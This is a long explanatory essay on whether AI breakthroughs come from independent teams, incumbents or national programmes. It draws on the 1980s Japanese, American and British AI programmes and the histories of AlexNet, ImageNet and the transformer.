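# Do AI breakthroughs come from small independent teams or from national programmes?

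## The question, its terms and the competing answers

Advances in artificial intelligence have come from start-ups, university departments, the research arms of large technology companies and laboratories on government contracts. Economists, sociologists of science and people in the AI industry disagree about which of these contributes most to progress. The answer affects which groups a government should fund if it wants more AI progress, and which it needs to monitor if it wants to steer that progress.

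The dispute sharpened in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company that grew out of, and was funded by, a hedge fund, released a model called R1. According to Fortune (2025), R1 matched o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued a national AI plan in 2017. The plan's target for 2025, in DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), was "major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI". R1 appeared in that target year, but the timing does not show whether the plan helped.

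### Two kinds of breakthrough

People use the word "breakthrough" to mean either a new method of building or training AI systems that others can adopt, or a system that sets a new level of ability, whatever methods went into it. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each of a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, is a method. So is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

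Who gets credit for a breakthrough can depend on whether the word means a new method or an advance in what systems can do. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI, a much younger and smaller company, used it to build ChatGPT, so Google gets credit for the method and OpenAI for the advance in what systems can do. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the same distinction in an interview that CSET translated as *The Scientists Most Needed Today*. Poo thought DeepSeek's R1 was comparable in performance to OpenAI's o1, but saw it as development "from 1 to 100" rather than an advance "from 0 to 1" like backpropagation or the transformer. In Poo's view, development "from 1 to 100" may matter more.

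The two senses are also hard to separate, because the value of a method can depend on how much computing power its user has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. A laboratory with few chips could therefore have invented the transformer and seen only a fraction of its advantage.

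### Compute, weights and the frontier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate it with a standard formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. The factor of six is a rule of thumb. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

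Parameters are also called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. Open source also requires releasing things such as the code and the training data. Open weights make it harder to say who is responsible for an advance, because a team that downloads a strong model starts from somebody else's training run.

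"Frontier model" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival criteria, including capability relative to other models, capability combined with risk, and a fixed threshold of training compute. The relative criterion is the most useful for comparing developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A model can lose that status when more capable models appear, so any claim that a country or company "reached the frontier" needs a date.

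### Four sources instead of two

A choice between small teams and the state leaves out too many cases, such as Google or a university scientist who follows their own hunch on a public grant. Most breakthroughs come from one of four sources.

| Source | Who chooses the direction | Who pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent team: a start-up or research group outside both a state programme and a large established company | The team | Investors or founders, sometimes a grant | DeepSeek |
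| Incumbent: a large company already established before the advance | The company | Its existing business | Google, with the transformer |
| Undirected public funding | The researchers | Government | Grants for projects that scientists propose |
| National programme: a government effort that sets technical goals, picks participants and coordinates them | Officials | Government | The US military's speech recognition programme of the 1970s |

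These categories overlap. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced Tech Labs, an initiative that, according to the Good Science Project, is to give independent research teams $10–50 million a year each. The teams would be in charge of the work but funded by the state. China's 2017 plan also combines approaches. One of its principles describes the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings" as a strength, and the next leaves the choice of technical route to companies. Firms also change category over time. OpenAI started as an independent team, but it counts as an incumbent relative to any newcomer that makes an advance today.

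### Many small bets, or a state that takes risks

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks research funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank". The University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* summarises the evidence, a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in which smaller teams did the more disruptive work. Evans attributes this to large teams building on recent successes while small ones go back to older, neglected ideas. Nobody can tell in advance which neglected idea will succeed, so a funder should back many small efforts and expect most to fail. These efforts should be largely disconnected, presumably because teams in constant contact drift towards the same ideas and then fail together.

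Evans and his co-authors make an exception for questions so expensive that only one huge collaboration can answer them, such as those that need the Large Hadron Collider. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether training a frontier model is that sort of project.

None of this is a case against government involvement. The NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the team-size study. Evans also leads a $20 million project to forecast discoveries and direct money towards them, described in the University of Chicago's *NSF awards $20 million to build AI models that predict scientific discoveries*. If it works, funders would need to take less risk than Evans now advises.

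Some people who run small laboratories agree about size, for their own reasons. *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, a founder of the laboratory Answer.AI, who wants a handful of brilliant generalists because huge teams of specialists create organisational friction. But Answer.AI builds applications on top of existing models, which is much cheaper than training new ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that if more investment meant more innovation, big firms would already have monopolised it. But DeepSeek itself had substantial resources, since the hedge fund behind it had a stock of 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

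The economist Mariana Mazzucato focuses first on who carries the early risk. In the talk *The Entrepreneurial State* (2014), she traced the iPhone's features to decades of government-funded research, crediting DARPA with the internet and the voice assistant Siri, and the Department of Defense with satellite positioning. *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist* (Mazzucato, 2026) extends the argument to AI. In the 1970s, DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford Research Institute that led to systems with a 1,000-word vocabulary. The agency kept investing in language technology through the 1980s and 1990s, long before voice assistants made money.

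Mazzucato goes further than saying that governments should pay for basic science. She holds that agencies such as DARPA shaped the direction and pace of the work, and she wants public missions to guide AI in the same way. She and Evans largely agree on risk. A World Economic Forum article (2015) that makes the case for public investment also recommends a diversified portfolio and warns that failure is more likely than success. They differ mainly on direction, because Evans would leave it to scattered teams and Mazzucato would have the state set goals for those teams.

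Critics doubt that officials can do this well. In an IMF profile of Mazzucato (2020), the economist Arthur Diamond objects that government decision-makers lack the detailed knowledge, and the freedom to follow hunches, that breakthroughs require. Alberto Mingardi, a historian of political thought, argues instead that Mazzucato has not proved that the agencies were aiming at the results for which they now get credit. If DARPA paid for speech research to meet a military need and a phone company later found another use for it, that supports spending on research much more than it supports planning.

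### Scale, and the institutions in between

Others think the quantity of chips now matters more than the quality of ideas, whoever pays for them. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains how this favours rich companies: compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, warned that the cost of compute could keep start-ups out and protect large companies from their competition. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising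 3.5-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues offer the most direct measurement. They estimated how much the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, depended on training compute, release date and developer. The scores came from a broad knowledge test. Compute explained only about a third of the variation across all the models, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Technique mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

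These figures support the scale view for breakthroughs in the second sense, new levels of ability. They are weaker evidence about the first sense, because almost every model in the sample presumably uses the transformer, so comparing them cannot show how much the transformer contributed. The compute formula also leaves out much of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that developers now add after the main training run. Nor does the result require the chips to belong to a company. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that industry groups used far more powerful hardware than academic ones, but noted that government-sponsored laboratories in China gave researchers unusually generous funding and compute.

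Incumbents once looked weaker. According to *The genius of the amateur* in Works in Progress, Fortune 500 companies won 47% of the R&D 100 awards, given annually for significant new technologies, in 1975 and 6% in 2006. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a start-up, expects ideas to become more important again in AI too. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. A year later Epoch AI still described the story as "dominated by scale".

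Charles Eesley, who studies entrepreneurship at Stanford University, thinks the argument between state and market misses the decisive part, the institutions that carry research into commerce. *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'* lists several: university offices that license inventions, applied-research institutes, accelerators that coach new companies, and networks of experienced founders. Its main example is Silicon Valley. Stanford opened an industrial park beside its laboratories in 1951 and a licensing office in 1970, and federal research money flowed through these channels for decades. Eesley uses this to reconcile Mazzucato with the economist Josh Lerner, who found that most government attempts to engineer innovation underperform. In Eesley's account, public money has a lasting and growing effect only where these institutions are strong. This is plausible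 as an account of how industries grow, but it explains less about where new methods come from. Eesley also concedes that access to compute, one of AI's main bottlenecks, has no settled institution of this kind yet.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Two problems affect all the evidence for these positions. The first is survivorship bias, the error of judging a method by its successes alone because the failures left no record. In a 2024 interview, Liang said he expected only two or three of the six Chinese start-ups competing with DeepSeek to survive. A history that covers only the survivors will make start-ups look like a reliable route to the frontier. A study of history's greatest laboratories has the same flaw, because it cannot show how many mediocre laboratories followed the same rules.

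A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose 1,000 small teams spend $10 million each and ten succeed, while five national programmes spend $1 billion each and two succeed. Small teams made ten of the 12 breakthroughs, but the programmes succeeded 40 times as often per attempt. The teams did better per dollar, spending $1 billion per breakthrough against the programmes' $2.5 billion. Nobody can calculate either rate from a list of the breakthroughs alone.

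The bias can run the other way with public money, because a government's failures are often more visible than its successes. Mazzucato gives the example of two loan guarantees from the US Department of Energy in 2009, $465 million for the carmaker Tesla and $500 million for the solar-panel maker Solyndra. The government took the blame when Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, but got nothing from Tesla's success.

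The other problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the programme or the team. Tesla might have found the money elsewhere. Without DARPA, speech recognition might have arrived ten years later, or at much the same time from a telephone company's laboratory. The same doubt applies to independent teams, since a group that publishes first may have been only months ahead of another. Eesley writes that without Silicon Valley's institutions the same federal money "would have produced papers" and no industries. That may well be right, but it can't be checked against a Silicon Valley that lacked the industrial park and the licensing office.

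## National AI programmes of the 1980s in Japan, the United States and Britain

Japan, the United States and Britain each started a large national AI programme between 1982 and 1984. Japan's came first, and alarm about Japan helped the other two win funding. Historians and invited evaluators examined the Japanese and American programmes in detail, including their failures, so survivorship bias is less of a problem here than in most evidence on where breakthroughs come from.

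All three programmes backed the leading approach to AI at the time, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as facts and rules and the computer worked out what followed from them. The approach had recently produced expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. MYCIN, for example, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's AI, got much less attention.

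### Japan's bet on logic programming

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had long helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign computer makers. By the late 1970s they had largely done so, and the ministry wanted a project that would produce something original. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relays an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on it.

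A committee from universities, industry and government settled the technical direction before the research began. It started in 1979 with a wide range of candidates, including computers that reason from stored knowledge, machines for very large databases, fast workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation. It agreed on the project's objectives by the end of 1980 and on the target technologies by the end of 1981, after more than 100 meetings. It chose to combine reasoning from knowledge with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software.

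A logic program consists of facts and rules from which a computer derives new facts. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carol's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can derive that Ann is Carol's grandparent. Each such step is called a logical inference. The committee wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second. Typical workstations of the time made about 100,000, so the prototype had to be at least 1,000 times faster.

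Choosing the language so early let engineers design machines to run it while programmers wrote software in it. But if logic programming turned out to be the wrong choice, the machines, the operating system and the applications would all have been built for the wrong language.

In 1982 MITI and the computer companies set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). ICOT planned to spend three years on basic technologies, four on subsystems and three on the full prototype, and MITI later added an eleventh year. Annual spending rose from under ¥3 billion in the first stage to about ¥7 billion between 1989 and 1991. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. This was small by industry standards, since IBM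 alone spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

The first problem was the programming language. ICOT began with Prolog, then the best-known logic programming language, but found it had no built-in way to do several things at once. Prolog tries one rule at a time and backs up when a rule leads nowhere, which suits a machine with 1,000 processors poorly. The researchers looked at newer languages, including one the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro had devised while visiting ICOT in 1982. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT then designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses. In this family of languages, a process that has picked a rule can't go back and try another. This makes it much easier to run many processes side by side, but it removes the automatic search through alternatives that had been a large part of Prolog's appeal.

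Furukawa considered Ueda's language the achievement that mattered most to the project's success. ICOT based its own language, KL1, on it, then built parallel machines and an operating system for KL1. So the planners corrected their course, but only within logic programming.

The other problem was competition from ordinary computers. ICOT's special machines improved quickly. The processor filled more than ten circuit boards in its first workstation, three in the next model, and only one in the parallel machines. But general-purpose chips were improving just as steadily. If a special machine starts out ten times faster than an ordinary one, and the ordinary one quadruples in speed every three years, about the rate at which Furukawa said chips were gaining memory and circuits, then an unchanged special design loses its lead in five years. ICOT did keep redesigning its machines, but the makers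 of ordinary chips could spread the cost of each new design over a mass market.

ICOT's prototype reached about 150 million inferences a second, within the range planned in 1981. By then few people outside the project had a reason to want it. Most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, and the version for computers running Unix, a widely used operating system, was too slow for large programs. Japan funded a two-year follow-on project, starting in 1993, to adapt KL1 and its operating system to Unix machines, the kind of computer the original project had meant to move away from.

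### Evaluations by people with a stake

ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate the project in June 1992. Most already knew the project well, and several had built careers in logic programming. Shapiro (1992) described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, as one logic programmer after another praised the project and asked for more years of funding. Shapiro agreed that the funding should continue. The evaluators' criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their praise.

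Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technical goals, and that its applications showed that logic programming was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. One reason was that ICOT had developed the applications itself, in what Shapiro called "an artificial setup", when the people who needed such programs should have written them. Shapiro proposed about 50 grants of ¥10 million a year each for research groups anywhere in the world that wanted to use or improve ICOT's software. The grants would have cost about ¥500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the project's average annual budget. The groups would have chosen their own problems, though they would still have had to work with ICOT's language.

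Bibel (1992) wrote in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the project would count as "a total failure" if judged by its immediate economic impact, but he rejected that measure for basic research and expected the long-run impact to be large, possibly enormous. More than 30 years later, that forecast looks half right at best. Today's AI does run on massively parallel chips, as the planners expected, but it uses neural networks rather than logic programs. It is also unclear how much ICOT contributed to those chips, since parallel computing had many other supporters in the 1980s.

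The best defence of the project is the people it trained. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who spent a year at ICOT, thought that most foreign observers had missed this. His *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) describes engineers from rival companies working together, which was unusual in Japan, using email and publishing their results abroad. An unusually high proportion of them earned doctorates, and several became professors at major universities. Tick conceded that one could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, and that the manufacturers could presumably have learned as much about chip design from a more conventional target.

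But Tick also doubted whether each new generation would need a national project of this size to build such networks. Tick thought a permanent institute of computer science could train people equally well without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline. So even this defence is a better argument for public spending on research than for MITI's 1981 plan.

### Strategic Computing and the problem of connection

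The American response, the Strategic Computing Initiative, ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to a figure the historian Alex Roland eventually obtained through a freedom of information request. DARPA had asked Roland and his colleague Philip Shiman to write the initiative's history, but withdrew the funding after quarrelling with them over who would control the findings. Roland and Shiman found better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former staff than in DARPA's files (*Strategic Computing*, 2002).

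Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, designed the programme as a pyramid. Research facilities and services formed the base, followed by chips, new kinds of computer, AI software and, at the top, machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to advance all the layers at once and make sure they fitted together, whereas most funders pick separate problems or support a whole field and hope that it prospers.

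DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress and the armed services to support the agency's AI programme, and he insisted that it deliver products. DARPA therefore promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy, each with a timeline. The Army's vehicle would need software that could interpret camera images. That software would need very fast parallel computers, which would need better chips. A delay in any of these would hold up everything that depended on it.

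Kahn and Cooper never agreed on how to run the programme. Kahn thought research too unpredictable for a detailed schedule and wanted to follow whatever looked promising, while Cooper wanted the military products to determine which technologies DARPA developed. Lynn Conway, the computer scientist DARPA hired to carry out the plan, put Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines into the same document in October 1983 without reconciling them. All three had left by the end of 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long.

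The technical layers also failed to work together. Researchers developed several useful components for expert systems, such as methods for reasoning under uncertainty, but could not combine them in one general-purpose system. The hardware could process millions of points from a camera image, but no vision program could reliably turn them into a coherent picture of the road. The AI researchers never managed to exploit the powerful parallel computers that other teams had built for the programme. One of Carnegie Mellon University's experimental self-driving vehicles went on the road with a laptop from outside the programme.

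DARPA had the same hardware problem as Japan. It bought its researchers Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the main AI programming language, Lisp, just as the field was turning to general-purpose workstations. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems soon undermined the Lisp machine industry, which collapsed.

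DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought it a conceit that anyone could orchestrate a technology this complex, and cut support for expert systems because they showed little promise. Stephen Squires, a DARPA manager who stayed for the whole decade, steered the remaining work towards high-performance computing. The programme closed in June 1993, largely unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman.

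The two historians' explanation is that Strategic Computing was planned like the Apollo moon programme, although the two were different kinds of task. Apollo's engineers already had the components they needed, or could see how to get them, and more money could get a lagging part back on schedule. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented, so nobody could plan how they would fit together. The historians conclude that at this stage of research, a funder does better to develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them.

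This argument is persuasive for vision and expert systems, where researchers didn't know what a solution would look like. The evidence that better management would have made no difference is weaker. The programme lost its founders after two years and then went through budget crises in 1986 and 1987, so nobody saw what Kahn's plan could do with stable leadership and funding.

### Speech recognition and other successes

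Some parts of Strategic Computing did very well. Speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. The Navy adopted two of the programme's expert systems for planning and analysis. DART, a logistics program that DARPA added later, helped the US military plan transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART alone justified everything the programme spent on AI, though they don't vouch for the calculation. DARPA also supported MOSIS, a service that made chips to university researchers' designs, so they could test ideas that had previously required a company's factory. DARPA's funding also helped turn massively parallel computers from research projects into working products, although they remained very hard to program.

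The speech work is the most informative of these successes because DARPA had tried it before, in the Speech Understanding Research programme that Mazzucato cites. That programme cost $3 million a year for five years. Lawrence Roberts, then head of the computing office, had wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but advisers talked the target down to 1,000 words in a quiet room. One system, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the target or passed it. But DARPA had never settled the details of the test, and the resulting dispute helped end the programme before its planned second phase.

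Much of the lasting value came from a statistical approach that few of the participants had favoured. Most teams gave their computers rules of English and information about the speaker and the subject. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who had moved to Carnegie Mellon, relied instead on statistics such as the probability that one word would follow another. Their system soon began to outperform the others. They later worked at IBM, left because they thought the company was too slow to sell simpler products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Dragon later won DARPA contracts, and in 1997 it released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. A state programme, an established company and an independent team all contributed to that product.

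When DARPA resumed its speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Each year DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards tested competing systems on the same tasks, including systems from groups outside the programme. Everyone could see which methods worked, and the best ones spread quickly. The National Research Council cautions that this approach may have narrowed the range of methods people were willing to try.

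In speech recognition, DARPA set the problem and the test and let the teams choose their methods, whereas ICOT chose its method first and left the question of whether it was better than the alternatives until the end. Speech was perhaps also an easier case, since the statistical approach already looked promising by 1975. But vision had looked promising in 1983 too, which is a reason not to base a whole programme on one forecast.

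### Alvey: a broader and vaguer programme

Britain was invited to take part in Japan's Fifth Generation project, and a delegation of British academics, civil servants and business people attended the project's conference in Japan in October 1981. Talks between the computer makers ICL of Britain and Fujitsu of Japan suggested that companies would cooperate only in narrow areas, and the delegation decided that Britain would do better to run its own programme. A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, then drew up the plan.

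The Alvey Programme ran from 1984 to 1990 on a budget of about £350 million, of which the government provided £200 million and industry the rest. It supported four fields: advanced chips, knowledge-based AI, software engineering and human-computer interaction. It also paid for a communications network. Alvey did not require its projects to build one machine or use one language, so it was much less exposed than ICOT to a single bad technical choice.

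This breadth made success hard to define. ICOT had a speed target and DARPA had promised a vehicle that could drive itself, while Alvey's main purpose was to reverse the decline of Britain's information technology industry. ICL still lost its independence in 1990, when Fujitsu bought an 80% stake. But one company's sale is little evidence of the quality of the research, and Alvey provides the weakest evidence about breakthroughs of the three programmes.

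### ARPA's earlier grants

DARPA had earlier funded AI differently. In 1962, when it was still called ARPA, it opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office gave most of its AI money to a few laboratories, first at MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon), then at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute. MIT's Project MAC spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, recalled building up the subject "in whatever fashion we thought best".

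Officials chose the laboratories but let the researchers choose most of the problems. This was close to undirected public funding, although Licklider justified it by the military's need for better command systems. The funding was also far more concentrated than the small, scattered investments that James Evans recommends.

An even looser arrangement had already produced Lisp. In 1957 the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory at MIT verbally agreed to give two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they supervised some graduate students. McCarthy developed Lisp there, and its automatic memory management later influenced mainstream languages such as Java.

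The National Research Council credits ARPA's support in the 1960s with turning AI from a collection of small projects into a scientific discipline. Companies helped start the field but were less willing to wait for results. IBM researchers took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI, but by about 1960 an internal IBM report had argued against broad support for it. Government funding could sustain work that took decades to yield benefits, as well as the training of people who took that work elsewhere.

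This account is probably somewhat too favourable to the early grants. It draws on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had reason to remember generous funding fondly. The laboratories were also working in a new field, where large advances may have been easier to find. Their freedom did not prevent them from choosing a poor direction. Stanford researchers developed the first expert systems over many years with NASA and DARPA money, and DARPA later invested in that technology through Strategic Computing, without success. Its planners took the mistaken direction from leading researchers who had largely set their own agenda.

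ARPA's approach changed for political as well as scientific reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the military to research with a direct military use. In 1973 a British report by the mathematician James Lighthill raised further doubts about AI. DARPA began to ask for more reports and more tangible results. About 60% of the money in its later Strategic Computing programme went to industry, and more than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

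By the National Research Council's classification, US federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988. Spending on applied research grew faster, from $62 million to $188 million. The boundary between the two categories is rather arbitrary, but there is no sign in these figures that Strategic Computing took money away from basic research overall.

Strategic Computing may still have drawn attention away from better ideas. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead. The programme did leave networking out until the late 1980s. But Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a publicly funded physics laboratory, and the web ran on the internet, which grew out of earlier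 DARPA research. The example favours letting researchers follow their own ideas, but it is not an argument against public funding.

### Three programmes, one decade

These programmes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The American and British plans were partly reactions to the Japanese one, all three backed rule-based AI, and in both Japan and the United States the special hardware was overtaken by the same rapidly improving ordinary computers. The same kind of planning might have done better in a different decade. If general-purpose chips had stopped improving in 1985, ICOT's decision to build parallel machines could have looked far-sighted.

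Private companies backed the same technologies and also failed. Strategic Computing attracted a great deal of venture capital to AI, and much of it went into expert systems and Lisp machines. The start-ups Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which had DARPA's support, returned to their earlier niches. Thinking Machines, which made the programme's best-known parallel computer, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Some observers blame DARPA for shielding it from the market for too long, whereas a large company such as Intel could work with the agency and survive a failed project. State money therefore influenced some of these failures, so they are an imperfect comparison. Even so, they suggest that independent investors missed the danger as well as officials.

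Officials did add commitments that spanned many layers of technology at once. An investor who backed a Lisp machine company could lose that investment and move on, but ICOT had tied its language, machines and applications to a single choice, and DARPA had promised Congress products that depended on unsolved problems. Such commitments are riskiest when the method is still unproven. A government that trains a language model today faces a task closer to Apollo's, because others have already published the methods it uses.

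## Where major AI advances since 2012 came from

Most of the best-known AI advances since 2012 use neural networks, which the planners of the 1980s paid little attention to. Four of these advances have well-documented histories: AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs; the transformer; OpenAI's GPT language models; and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins. No national AI programme produced any of them, but governments paid for some of what went into them, including most of the data used for AlphaFold 2.

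### AlexNet, 2012

In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered a contest in recognising objects in photographs. A program had five guesses at each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Their entry, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best. The 15.3% came from averaging several networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18%, would also have won comfortably.

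AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of learned numbers across an image. The same grid can detect an edge anywhere in the image, and later layers combine edges into textures and parts of objects. Yann LeCun had already trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

AlexNet was new in its size and in the techniques that made it possible to train. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) gives its size as 60 million parameters. Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x. Earlier networks usually passed x through a smooth curve that flattens at both ends, and training makes little progress where the curve is flat. AlexNet used max(0, x), which keeps rising for any positive x, and in one test this made training six times faster. The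 three researchers also switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so that the network could not rely on memorising its examples.

Krizhevsky wrote the code to train the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so each held half of it. Training took five to six days.

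Hinton had moved to Toronto from the United States in 1987, partly because the military paid for most American AI research. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes the Canadian support that followed, which came from the country's science and engineering research council and from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), funded jointly by governments and private donors. In 2004 Hinton and several colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme, which Hinton led for ten years. The researchers wrote its aims themselves, which were to understand how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

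This was undirected public funding, and small compared with Japan's or America's programmes. CIFAR published Sandusky's article to celebrate Hinton's Nobel Prize, so it focuses on the members who became famous. Neural-network research also continued elsewhere. LeCun spent most of the 1990s at AT&T, and in 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at a Swiss research institute won image-recognition contests with convolutional networks running on graphics cards. Without CIFAR, somebody else might have made the breakthrough a little later.

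Canada's national AI strategy began in 2017, five years after AlexNet. The Logic describes it as a $125 million bet and the first of its kind in the world. Hinton was among those who advised the government on the strategy, so in this case the breakthrough helped produce the national programme.

### Who paid for ImageNet

AlexNet also depended on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton University, began building in 2007. Most people in the field were trying to improve their methods at the time, but Li thought a shortage of examples was the bigger obstacle. Li's group took thousands of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database Princeton had developed with US government money, and searched the web for pictures of each. Around 49,000 people checked the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small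 paid tasks. The collection grew to about 14 million images. The contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures.

ImageNet had no large funder of its own. Li told the news site Quartz in 2017 that the project won none of the federal grants it applied for. The 2009 paper that introduced the collection acknowledged a National Science Foundation grant to one co-author and research grants from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. Public grant reviewers had turned down one of the most valuable AI projects of the decade, and it relied instead on university salaries and other people's grants. James Evans's advice that funders should act less like a big bank seems to apply here.

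The annual contest, which started in 2010, worked much like DARPA's speech recognition tests. Everybody got the same training pictures and test, and the organisers kept the answers secret. A method that most specialists had dismissed could therefore win them over in a single year.

Hinton and the two students then formed a company and sold it to Google for $44 million, after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind also bid. The company had no products, so Google was essentially paying to hire three people. In 2015 a team of four at Microsoft Research won the contest with ResNet, a network with 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

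### The transformer, 2017

Before 2017, most language networks processed a sentence one word at a time. This left much of a modern chip idle, because such chips can do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer can process a sentence's words in parallel.

For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get a score for each of them, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

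Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The number d is the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into weights. If the token "it" has final scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three earlier words, those words get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the computer can do this for every token in a text at once. However, the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 tokens need a million scores.

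Eight people at Google published the transformer design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They trained the larger of their two versions on eight Nvidia data-centre chips in three and a half days. It beat every earlier system on a standard test of translation from English to German. Stanford University's AI Index (2024) estimated that the computing cost about $900. That figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which surely cost far more.

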